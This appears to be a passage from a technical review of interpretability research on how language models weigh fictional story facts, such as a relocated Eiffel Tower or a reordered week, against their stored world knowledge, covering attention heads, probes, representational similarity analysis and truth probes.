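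*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tracked the real answer and the false one through the layers, using 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false answer in 96% of them. At the last token, the logit lens showed both answers' scores rising steadily, from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end, with the false answer pulling ahead after the fifth layer. The real answer's score never fell, as competition predicts. But this doesn't prove that the model recalled the real fact, because a sentence about who developed a phone makes any company's name more likely.

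The two attention heads that did most to help the real answer both attended to the false one. Like the suppressing head in the invented example, they lowered the score of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". In the tower story, a model could therefore answer "Paris" because it has lowered the score of "Rome", without raising the score of "Paris" above its usual level.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated these experiments and extended them to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They first had to repair the data, because GPT-2 small didn't give the real answer to almost half of the prompts meant for it. On the repaired data, they confirmed the main findings for both original models, but Llama 3.1 8B didn't show the same pattern.

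| Study | Model | Change | Answers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4b | One head × −0.7 | False | 26% | 86% |
| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Attention of two heads × 5 | Real | 4% | 50% |
| Ortu and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | Attention of three heads × 5 | Real | 30% | 50% |
| Dotsinski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Copying head off, or attention of two heads × 5 | Real | 15% | 22% |

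Llama may use many heads for this, or the logit lens may miss the important ones. Either way, researchers are unlikely to find a single "Paris head" in a current model.

Two further results from the reproduction limit how far the original experiments apply to stories. First, much of the preference for the false answer came from repetition. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, GPT-2 small gave the real answer 49.8% of the time instead of 5%. Second, many of the original prompts were about products whose names contain the answer, such as the Honda Aviator. The logit lens had found the real answer at the tokens of the product's name, but in fields where names don't contain the answer, the real answer was no longer strong at those tokens. Those fields are the better guide to cases like the Eiffel Tower, whose name doesn't contain "Paris".

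### Whether the model recalls Paris at all

In the invented example, the model always recalls Paris, and its answer depends only on whether Rome outweighs it. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that a statement in the prompt can also interfere earlier, by weakening the recall itself. They tested models that read both text and images on nearly 38,000 false statements about celebrities, artworks and buildings. After each statement, the prompt either named the subject or showed a picture of it, then asked the question. When asked for a building's country, Gemma-3-12B gave the real one only 2% of the time if the prompt named the building, but 83% if it showed a picture.

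To explain the difference, the researchers stopped the tokens of the name from attending to the false statement, starting at the first layer. The models then shifted strongly towards the real answer. Most of that shift disappeared when the researchers blocked the same attention but reset the MLP outputs at those tokens to their values from the normal run. So in the normal run, attention carries information from the false statement to the name, and the MLPs there contribute less of the real fact. With a picture, the model needs more layers to identify the building, and the suppression comes too late.

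This is the best evidence that what a model reads can keep a real fact out of its activations, rather than just make the fictional answer more probable. It doesn't show that the fact was overwritten, because Paraselli and colleagues measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed, not whether a probe could still find the real country in the activations at the name. Unlike Gemma, Ministral-3-8B gave the real country 89% of the time even when the prompt named the building.

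In the tower story, the model reads the first mention of the tower before it reads "Rome", so attention to "Rome" can suppress recall of the tower's real location only at later mentions. A probe for real locations should therefore do well at the first mention and worse at later ones. Even if the probe found nothing at later mentions, the model could still use attention to retrieve the real location from the first.

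### Searching for the losing fact

A model that answers "Rome" may still carry some trace of Paris at the end of the prompt. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, looked for a trace of the conflict itself. They gave Llama3-8B questions with passages that either supported or contradicted the answer it gave without a passage, and trained probes at the last token to tell the two kinds apart. The probes did no better than chance in the first layers, began to improve at around the 8th of the model's 32 layers, and reached about 90% accuracy at the 14th. Other probes, which predicted whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory, kept improving until the 16th layer. The model thus seems to detect the disagreement slightly before it selects an answer.

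Dotsinski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the closely related Llama 3.1 8B and found almost no sign of either answer in the first 15 layers. If the two models work alike, the probe detects the conflict in earlier layers than the logit lens detects the competing answers, so it must be picking up something other than two words that both score highly.

The probe may not be picking up a real-world fact. The main dataset makes its false passages by swapping one name for another. Jeripity Venkata (2026) points out in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that the rest of such a passage still fits the original name. A probe could therefore achieve high accuracy by detecting that the passage is odd. A signal that "Rome" clashes with something also wouldn't identify that something as Paris.

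Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, tried to measure the two sources separately. Earlier work had described reliance on the prompt or the weights as a position along a single direction in the activations. A single number of this kind cannot distinguish a case where both sources contribute strongly from one where both contribute weakly. Islam and colleagues therefore used two directions at right angles, *u*_C for the context and *u*_P for parametric knowledge, and split each vector into

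*h* = *h*_rest + *c* *u*_C + *p* *u*_P,

where *c* and *p* are the lengths of *h* along the two directions. Changing *c* and *p* by hand steered the models well. Depending on the model and dataset, they gave the same answer as when told in words which source to use in 83% to 96% of cases. When the sources conflicted, the final answer lay closer to the context direction, and when they agreed, closer to the parametric one. While the models wrote out an explanation before answering, both directions contributed.

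A parametric share above zero is not evidence that the real fact, Paris, survives alongside the false one. The directions represent where an answer comes from rather than the answer itself, so the same *u*_P would serve for Paris and for Warsaw. The contributions are also shares of |*c*| + |*p*|, and because a vector almost never has a component of exactly zero along a given direction, the parametric share would almost always be above zero anyway.

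A search for Paris with the logit lens could miss it, because some directions in the residual stream hardly affect the score of any word. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, call the 5% of directions with the weakest effect the dark space and found that models use it to process context. They shuffled this part of the activations between token positions in layers 20 to 23 and measured how often the model gave a false passage's answer a higher probability than the real one. In Qwen3-8B the share fell from 88% to 22%, but only to 81% when they shuffled a different set of directions as a control. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it fell only from 83% to 65%. Shuffling the dark space hardly affected either model's answers to factual questions without a passage.

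More importantly, weakening the passage made the real answer and a plausible but unrelated one more probable by almost the same amount. If the real fact were still intact behind the false one, the real answer should have gained more. In the story, weakening Rome would help Madrid as much as Paris. That would make sense if the model had never fully recalled Paris, as Paraselli and colleagues' results suggest. But an equal gain preserves any lead Paris already had over Madrid, so the experiment doesn't show that the real fact is gone.

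Some answers that a model doesn't give still leave a clear trace in its intermediate layers. *CoRect* (2026) reports that in over 56% of a model's errors, the right answer ranked high in an intermediate layer before dropping. In 128 of these cases, it ranked first until the last layer. A search of only the model's final scores would have missed these answers, whatever their source.

So far the evidence favours competition between the real-world fact and the story's version over complete overwriting, though the prompt can weaken the real-world fact before the two answers' scores are compared. None of these studies trained a probe to read the real answer at each mention and each layer, for subjects new to the probe, which would be needed to show that the answer had disappeared.

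### What tips the balance

If the real-world fact and the story's version compete to be the model's answer, strengthening either one should make the model choose it more often. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested this by repeating Yu and colleagues' experiment on 31 open models and adding facts from five other fields. Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the share of false answers in every model, by between 0.01 and 0.57, with a median of 0.19. Repetition also increased false answers, and stating the false capital just twice made Pythia models of every size choose it 85% to 97% of the time. A story that keeps returning to the tower in Rome strengthens the false answer in both ways.

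Other influences on the model's answer have little to do with what the text claims. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's share of false answers from 29% to 93% but lowered Qwen3-4B's by 28 percentage points. Changing "is London" to "is not London" lowered the largest Pythia model's share of false answers by 42 points but hardly affected the smallest one, presumably because it copied the city regardless of the "not".

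The wording of the question had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B never chose the real capital when asked in the standard format, but chose it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with a phrase such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Neither figure measures how firmly the model holds the real fact. The difference between them also makes it risky to compare answers to "In the story, where is the tower?" with answers to "Of course, the tower is in", even if the story stays the same.

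Larger models tended to favour the real answer more, and so did most models when the country was well known. But Fouilhé and colleagues found no such effect of fame in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, possibly because these models had seen enough training text to learn even obscure capitals well. Training after the initial phase, such as training to follow instructions, made real answers more common in the Ministral-3 Instruct models but less common in Qwen3. Ortu and colleagues report that models give the real answer more often when the two answers are similar words. Rome and Paris, as European capitals, are probably similar enough for this to matter.

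Earlier studies disagreed widely about whether models usually follow the text or their training. In one, models kept to their trained answers 47% of the time, and in another they followed the text about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers were comparing different situations. A model may see only a false text, it may have committed to its own answer first, or the task may specify which source to use. The study tested five chat models in these situations with 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer. The last column comes from a smaller set of 100 questions.

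| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

DeepSeek's figure in the middle column is low partly because a quarter of its replies there gave neither answer. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. Changing the instruction affected the outcome more than anything else in the study, and almost completely reversed it in three of the models, even though the prompt still contained the same false sentence. These models must still have had access to the real fact in some form, though they could have recalled it afresh from the question.

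Fame mattered mainly once a model had given its own answer. Llama 4 Maverick then switched to the false answer for 85% of the obscure subjects and 54% of the famous ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact changes over time or is open to dispute is a better predictor than fame, and that models are harder to persuade about changeable facts. In contrast, Jeripity Venkata found that for mostly stable facts, fame predicted resistance but the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry did not. The Eiffel Tower's location is famous and stable, so Jeripity Venkata's result is probably more relevant.

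Telling a model to ignore a text doesn't fully remove the text's influence. In *Task Matters* (2025), a contradicting passage lowered accuracy even when the task required only the model's own knowledge, but implausible passages lowered it less than plausible ones. If this applies to fiction, a story in which someone carries the tower off overnight should interfere less with answers about reality than a plausible travel guide that puts the tower in Rome.

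### From false statements to stories

A false statement without context, such as "The capital of Poland is London", could be a mistake, a lie or the start of a game, so a model that then answers "London" hasn't clearly made an error. A question about the tower story avoids this ambiguity because it specifies which world it is about. How often a model chooses "London" over "Warsaw" after a bare statement is therefore a poor measure of how often it wrongly uses story facts to answer questions about reality.

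Models may also process stories differently. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) identified internal features that represent a story's characters, order of events and world. Disabling these features hurt performance on story completion and questions about narratives more than disabling random features did. It did not cause comparable harm on OpenBookQA, a test of general knowledge. A single sentence about Poland may hardly activate these features, and nobody has yet shown whether they influence whether a model uses the story's fact or the real one.

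The closest experiment to fiction concerns people's false beliefs. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that plans and runs experiments on other models. In one example, a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the model must answer one question about his belief and another about reality. The prompt doesn't give the real location, New Jersey, so the model has to recall it from its weights, as it does with Paris in the tower story. In Steele and colleagues' tests with paintings and beliefs, the prompt stated both the real fact and the one that contradicted it.

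In Pythia-1B, disabling one head in layer 4 cut accuracy on questions about beliefs from 86% to 34% but left accuracy about reality at 71%. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy about reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about beliefs to 100%. Since different heads serve the two kinds of question, this is some evidence for separate storage. But disabling the three heads also improved answers about beliefs, so they evidently push towards the real fact on both kinds of question, as they would if the two facts competed. Pythia-1B is a small model, and a larger one may separate the two better.

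Some of the findings should carry over to stories. The scores for Rome and Paris will add up in the same way because of how the model is built. Coherence and repetition should favour Rome, and asking about reality should favour Paris, although the sizes of these effects need measuring again. The same attention heads probably won't be involved, since they already differ between topics.

The suppression of recall most needs testing, because a story requires more of the model than a false statement does. The model has to set aside one real fact and still use others, as in Yamin and colleagues' question about a Paris in Italy. Asking what metal the tower is made of is a strict test of this, because the model recalls both iron and Paris from the name "Eiffel Tower". If reading "Rome" weakened everything the MLPs recall at that name, the model would lose both facts.

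Paraselli and colleagues' method could settle this. A researcher would stop mentions of the tower after the story from attending to "Rome" and see which answers change. If "Paris" becomes much more probable and "iron" stays the same, the story suppresses only the fact it contradicts. If both become more probable, the story weakens recall of everything about the tower, and the model's correct answers about its metal depend on the recall that remains.

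## Whether the story rearranges the concepts themselves

Moving the tower to Rome changes one fact, but a story can also change a whole system. The week in Mara's Rome could run Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday and then start again, so every day would lose both of its usual neighbours. The strongest evidence for overwriting comes from experiments with reordered weeks like this one.

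Models once had trouble with far smaller redefinitions. In one test from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the prompt redefines π as 462 and the model must give its first digit. In more than half of the model families, the largest model did no better than chance. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested newer models on 1,244 items from that project. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%.

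A redefinition also affects a model's predictions when the model isn't asked about it. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) gave a model a prompt that redefined "letter" to mean "mouse", then had it complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". The probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, while that of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%. These results don't show whether the model's representation of the redefined thing has changed.

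### Measuring the shape of a week

Without any story, a model's activations for the seven days of the week form a rough circle in calendar order. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures how well this arrangement matches a given order.

Researchers first run the model on many prompts about each day and average the activations, so that differences in wording cancel out. The average for day *i* is its centroid, *c*ᵢ. They then subtract the mean of all seven centroids, because activations in a language model mostly point in the same direction and the differences between days are small by comparison. With *c̃*ᵢ for the result, the distance between two days is

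*D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(*c̃*ᵢ, *c̃*ⱼ).

Seven days give 21 pairs. The template for a cycle contains the distance that each pair should have, counted in steps the shorter way round:

*T*ᵢⱼ = min(|*i* − *j*|, 7 − |*i* − *j*|),

where *i* and *j* are the two days' positions in the order. The RSA score is the Spearman correlation between *D* and *T*, which compares only how the pairs rank from nearest to farthest. A score of 1 means that the ranking fits perfectly, and 0 means that it is unrelated to the order.

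The story's week and the ordinary one have different templates. These are the distances from Monday:

| Day | Steps in the ordinary week | Steps in the story's week |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1 | 2 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 3 |
| Thursday | 3 | 1 |
| Friday | 3 | 1 |
| Saturday | 2 | 3 |
| Sunday | 1 | 2 |

The same changes apply to all the other days. Pairs that were 1 step apart are now 2 apart, pairs that were 2 apart are now 3 apart, and pairs that were 3 apart are now 1 apart. If the centroids form a perfect circle in the story's order, they score 1 against the story's template and −0.5 against the ordinary one. If they form a perfect circle in calendar order, the scores are reversed.

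The value of −0.5 depends on the scramble, and a different one could give a positive number. Averaged over many random scrambles, the templates for the ordinary and new orders are uncorrelated, so a model that had fully adopted each new order would score about 0 on the ordinary one. A model that represented both orders equally strongly would score roughly 0.7 on each.

### A new order learned from examples

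Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR* 2025) tested whether a model rearranges its concepts when its input uses them in a new way. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a square grid and generated long sequences by stepping at random from each word to one of its neighbours. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only the sequence, not the grid. After a long enough sequence, the model's average activations for the words also formed a grid, with neighbouring words close together.

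Park and colleagues shuffled the days of the week into a new ring and showed the model pairs of neighbours from it. Principal component analysis still found the calendar circle in the two directions along which the days' activations varied most, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth directions. Even so, the model's predictions followed the calendar only at first, and with enough examples they came to follow the new ring.

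Both orders could therefore be recovered from the same activations, and the weaker one matched the answers. That resembles separate storage, but the new ring may not have produced the answers. ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes a simpler mechanism for the grid. Attention heads called previous-token heads copy information about each word to the next position. Other heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it a more likely prediction. Since consecutive words in the sequence are always neighbours on the grid, predicting a word that followed the current one earlier always gives a valid answer.

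Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, while switching off random heads lowered it only to about 0.85. The grid in the activations remained without the induction heads, but switching off the previous-token heads damaged both the grid and accuracy. The grid could be a side effect of copying, because copying mixes each word's activations with those of a neighbour. In a simulation, adding the average of its neighbours to each of 16 random vectors was enough to produce a visible grid.

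Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying can't be the whole explanation. They mixed sequences from a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. When each supplied half of the text, they could recover both shapes from Llama-3.1-8B's activations, in directions at right angles to each other. They expected simple copying to produce one blended shape.

They also patched the last token's activations from a grid text into a ring text, which made grid neighbours more likely even for pairs that never appeared in the ring text. This is weak evidence, because the effect appeared only in the last few layers, where the patched activations may already contain the prediction made from the grid text. But the first result is useful for understanding fiction, because it suggests that a model can represent two arrangements of the same words at once, at least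 when it learned both from the prompt.

### A new order stated as a rule

A story can include explicit rules for its world. In *Context is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models a prompt that redefined the calendar by listing the days in a scrambled order and stating that the normal order did not apply. They asked questions such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?" and measured the activations at the last token of the prompt, three-quarters of the way through the layers. They calculated each day's centroid by averaging the activations from 36 questions about that day.

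In Gemma-31B, the imposed order scored +0.87 and the natural order −0.03, averaged over ten scrambles. With uncorrelated templates, an imposed score of 0.87 still allows a natural score of up to about 0.5, so it doesn't force the natural score to zero. For months, the imposed order scored +0.81 and the natural order +0.05. For the hours on a clock, the scores were +0.82 and −0.05.

The measurement could be misleading in several ways, and David and Fomin checked most of them. The arrangement of the days changed when the prompt gave their ordinary order, with a natural score of +0.87 and an imposed score of −0.10, so the model was not using one fixed arrangement that happened to suit many orders. They also compared the activations with all 5,040 possible orders of seven days. The stated order tied for the best fit, mostly with versions of itself that start on another day or run backwards. When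 they shuffled the days' labels at random 2,000 times, at most 0.8% of the shuffles scored as high as the real labels.

Another control tested whether the questions had created the order, since they required the model to count steps through it. In Gemma-31B, the imposed order still scored higher by 0.52 when the prompt only mentioned a day and by 0.46 when it put the day in a short story. This control is the most relevant to fiction, because a scene set on a Thursday seldom requires working out which day comes next.

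A rule could even change the type of structure. When the prompt arranged the same seven days in a family tree, with one day as the parent of two others, the circle disappeared and the days grouped by their level in the tree. Everyday nouns such as "river" and "lamp" also formed circles and trees, although they have no natural order and the model had no stored arrangement of them to adapt.

### Where the ordinary week survives

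All of these scores come from the last token. At the token for the day in the question, Gemma-31B's activations still followed calendar order. They shifted to the imposed order between that token and the end of the sentence.

The word "Rome" comes after the story's first mention of the tower, but the rule comes before the question. The model could therefore have used the rule to rearrange the days at their own tokens, but they stayed in calendar order.

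This detail also removes much of the apparent disagreement with Park and colleagues, who averaged activations at the days' own tokens. At those tokens, both studies found that the ordinary order of the week was stronger than the new one. The studies also differ in that Park and colleagues used examples, while David and Fomin used a rule. But Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which Park and colleagues found resistance, failed to adopt even a stated order in David and Fomin's test, scoring only 0.08. The difference in results is therefore poor evidence that rules are more powerful than examples.

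The reordered week only partly overwrites the ordinary one. The new order replaces the ordinary order where the model prepares its answer, but the ordinary order can still be recovered a few tokens earlier, where later tokens can attend to it.

Even at the last token, the activations could still encode the ordinary order when the natural score is near zero, because RSA on the full activations mostly reflects the directions along which the days differ most. A faint calendar circle in other directions, like the faint new ring that Park and colleagues found in the third and fourth directions, would hardly change the score. To look for it, researchers could train a probe for calendar positions on some scrambles and test it on others.

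### Swapping one day for another

David and Fomin used patching to test whether the model applies the stated order. Suppose the question is which day follows Monday in the story's week, and a researcher replaces the activations at "Monday" with those at "Thursday". If the model applies the story's order to the substituted day, it should answer "Sunday". Under a prompt with the ordinary week, the same replacement should give "Friday".

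Gemma-31B did this every time, in both kinds of prompt, across 42 pairs of days and two scrambles. Answers from the other order were no more common than expected by chance. A random vector of the same length had no effect beyond chance.

This shows that the model reads the day's identity from that token and combines it with the order in the prompt, but David and Fomin acknowledge that it doesn't show that the model uses the circle. They took each replacement from a prompt with the same order, so Thursday's activations may already have included the information that Sunday comes next. Inserting Thursday's activations from an ordinary prompt into the reordered one would test whether they supply only the day's identity.

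A simpler way to get "Sunday" is to find "Thursday" in the list and copy the next entry. The models' mistakes suggest that they do something like this. Gemma-31B was always right about the next day in the imposed order, but its accuracy was 57% when the questions asked for one to six steps and it had to answer immediately. Over the same distances in the ordinary week, it stayed close to perfect. If the new circle worked like the old one, moving four steps around it shouldn't be so much harder. When the model wrote out each step, it reached 100% on the imposed order as well.

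The model may not compute with the old circle either, even if researchers can see it in the activations. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The months form a circle at their own tokens, but the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 to February. When they patched activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February".

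The circle may not be continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gradually moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations from one weekday to the next. The output hardly changed near each day but changed abruptly in between, as if there were seven separate states arranged in a circle. This doesn't invalidate the RSA scores, which depend only on the seven points, but it is evidence against describing the model as moving continuously around an imposed week.

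Another possibility is that the new order at the last token partly reflects the days' places in the written list. Models find characters and boxes partly by the order in which they were introduced, and Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found the same for whole facts, such as "Alice eats the apple". Zhou estimated vectors for moving from one fact to another, such as from the first to the second, and tested them on new lists. Across all such moves among four facts, the vectors produced the intended answer 84% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B but only 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. A model could also track a numbered list of days by position, with Monday as "first" and Thursday as "second".

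List position can't explain everything, because it should produce a line rather than a circle. David and Fomin divided the distance between the first and last days by the typical distance between neighbours. The ratio was 2.09 when the prompt only listed the days and 1.09 when it also stated that the last day leads back to the first. It was 2.19 when the prompt named those two days together without relating them. The model evidently used the stated relation, at least to join the ends.

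### Smaller models

The new order forms better in some models than in others. The first two columns below give the RSA scores for days. The last two give the share of answers that followed the order in the prompt after one day's activations replaced another's, measured at the layer where the replacement worked best.

| Model | Imposed order | Natural order | Swap in reordered week | Swap in ordinary week |
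|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | +0.87 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-12B | +0.81 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-E4B | +0.72 | +0.06 | 89% | 48% |
| Gemma-E2B | +0.60 | −0.06 | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen-27B | +0.67 | −0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-9B | +0.10 | +0.44 | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen-4B | +0.31 | +0.24 | 73% | 100% |

David and Fomin conclude that small models form a rough version of the new order and that only larger ones use it cleanly. The Gemma models fit this conclusion. Qwen-9B fits less well, because its days stayed closer to calendar order, yet 89% of its answers after a swap followed the new order. The swap worked in early layers and the scores come from a late one, so the two measurements aren't strictly comparable. Still, if a model can answer by the new order without arranging the days that way, there is another reason to doubt that the arrangement produces the answer.

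Much of the evidence for competition between Rome and Paris comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters. If strong models can set aside the whole calendar when answering but weak ones can't, results from small models may exaggerate how much the real world interferes with a story.

### Structures the model represents but doesn't use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested what models can do with a structure once it has appeared in their activations. They used random walks like those of Park and colleagues with three Gemma-3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The models usually gave a valid next word when they were continuing a sequence in their own reply, but performance fell sharply when the same sequence was in the user's message and they had to reply with the next word. In the second case, only a few formatting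 tokens and the start of the reply separated the sequence from the answer, and the grid was just as clear in the activations as in the first.

A second task required the model to use the grid for something new. After the walk, the prompt gave up to ten examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it, and the model had to apply the rule to another word. The open models did poorly, scoring at best about 40% on the smaller grid. For a rule that moved one place down, picking any neighbour from the walk would score 33%. The grid had also become less distinct in the activations at the words in the examples. Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning that researchers can decode them but they don't affect the response.

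GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning, did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may be able to do the task.

Accuracy improved when Lepori and colleagues described the grid in words, listing each item with its coordinates. Some open models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid, and both Gemini models got almost everything right. The models could already work out the rule, but they had failed earlier because they couldn't use the grid's structure, even though it was visible in the open models' activations.

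A model reading a story might likewise arrange the days as the story requires and still plan a character's week by the ordinary calendar.

### Stating an order and showing it

The explicit grid and the redefined calendar suggest that models make better use of a structure when the prompt states it. One reason may be that attention can look up listed relations in the text, whereas a model given a random walk has to infer them from hundreds of steps. The comparison with David and Fomin is confounded by their use of mostly different, larger models. Lepori and colleagues' own comparison is better evidence because it changed how the same models learned the grid.

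Instructions and examples also lead to different internal states. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) used the same method to extract a vector for the same task from each kind of prompt. Either vector could help a model do the task without further guidance, but the two kinds of prompt did not produce a common representation, and the mechanisms behind the vectors overlapped only partly.

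In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the path of Gemma-2-27B's activations from token to token. In grid walks, the path became straighter as the context grew, and predictions improved as it straightened. The path was also straighter in natural text than in shuffled words. In prompts made of separate questions and answers, straightening was inconsistent and wasn't linked to whether the model solved the task.

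A novel is continuous text, and it often shows its rules instead of stating them. Mara might close the bakery on Monday night and open it "the next morning, a Thursday", without the novel mentioning a different calendar. Such a sentence gives the model one pair of neighbouring days, as in Park and colleagues' experiment, but it also states how they are related, as a rule does. None of these studies tested this intermediate case. Researchers could do so by using the same reordered week in two stories, one that states the new order and one that only shows it through what the characters do. They could then measure the usual and new orders in the model's activations, both at the day's own token and at the end of the sentence, and ask the model to plan a delivery four days after Monday. The answer should be Saturday in both stories, but a model that has the new week in its activations and can't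 use it will probably answer "Friday".

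## Whether the model comes to register the story as true

A model can link the Eiffel Tower with Rome, answer every question about the story correctly, and still treat "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as a false claim about the world. A probe for the tower's city can't detect this, because it shows only which city the activations represent. Researchers use a truth probe to find out whether the model represents the claim as true.

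### Training on plain statements

A truth probe learns from simple statements with no story around them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 800 true and 800 false ones. They saved the residual stream at each statement's last token and trained a classifier that computes

φ(*h*) = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where a higher score means "more likely true". They then kept *w* and *b* fixed, added a context, and scored new statements. Because the probe stays the same, any change in a statement's score comes from the model's activations.

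Context can change a probe's score for reasons unrelated to the context's content. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested probes on claims that followed a premise. For example, "The children are wet" should become more probable after a picture description that mentions four children playing in water. The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but often to irrelevant ones too. Testing the tower story therefore requires an unrelated story of the same length as a control.

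It may also be unclear which world the probe's "true" refers to. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that probes trained on facts about the real world also separate true from false statements about well-known fiction, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. A high score may therefore mean that a sentence is true in whichever world it is about. After the tower story, a sentence that puts the tower in Rome could be about the story or the real world.

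### Conversations that inverted the probe

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues mainly tested Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions. They added each question to the context twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and read the activations at the answer. They trained the probe on general questions about science and about the model itself, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" To measure how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, they calculated

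margin = Σᵢ [φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁺) − φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁻)],

where *a*ᵢ⁺ is the right answer to question *q*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ⁻ is the wrong one. Suppose the question is whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the probe gives "Yes" a score of 3 and "No" a score of −2. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If a story changed the scores to −1 and 2, it would add −3, because the wrong answer now looks truer than the right one. A context that raises or lowers both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged.

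A simple test showed that the first version of the probe was unreliable. Lampinen and colleagues inserted an exchange in which the user says it is opposite day and the model gives two wrong answers, including that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The margin for science questions then became negative. The probe had probably learned to recognise the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, labelling the answers by the real facts in both cases.

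They then replayed two long conversations to Gemma. In one, taken from an earlier publication, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the new probe's margin was negative for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences), but roughly unchanged for general facts. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the share of questions it answered correctly.

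| Questions about | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

After the conversation in which the model calls itself a god, Gemma got more than a third of the questions about its own identity wrong. So the effect extended somewhat beyond the topic of chakras, but not to general science.

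The inversion was fairly consistent across the layers where the probe worked, starting about a third of the way through the model. It also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The 12B version of Gemma showed a somewhat weaker inversion, and the 4B version showed hardly any change.

Two science-fiction stories had much less effect than the conversations. In each case, the user asks for a story and the model's reply contains it, although Gemini 2.5 wrote the stories and the researchers edited them. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the margin. The other story changed it somewhat more. It is about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model being tested. This second story is the better comparison because one of the conversations is on the same subject.

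### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues also studied role-play but found only small shifts. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five generic characters, such as an Athenian chronicler. The prompts described each persona's identity, era, way of speaking and limits of knowledge. When asked about its name, era or occupation, the model always answered in character.

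For each persona, the researchers collected 120 false claims that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They also collected 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. If playing Darwin made the model accept his beliefs, the first group should gain on the second. The measure was

gap = Δ_believed − Δ_rejected,

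where each Δ is the change in the average probe score once the model has the persona. At layer 56, the gap averaged +0.86 and was positive for all 15 personas.

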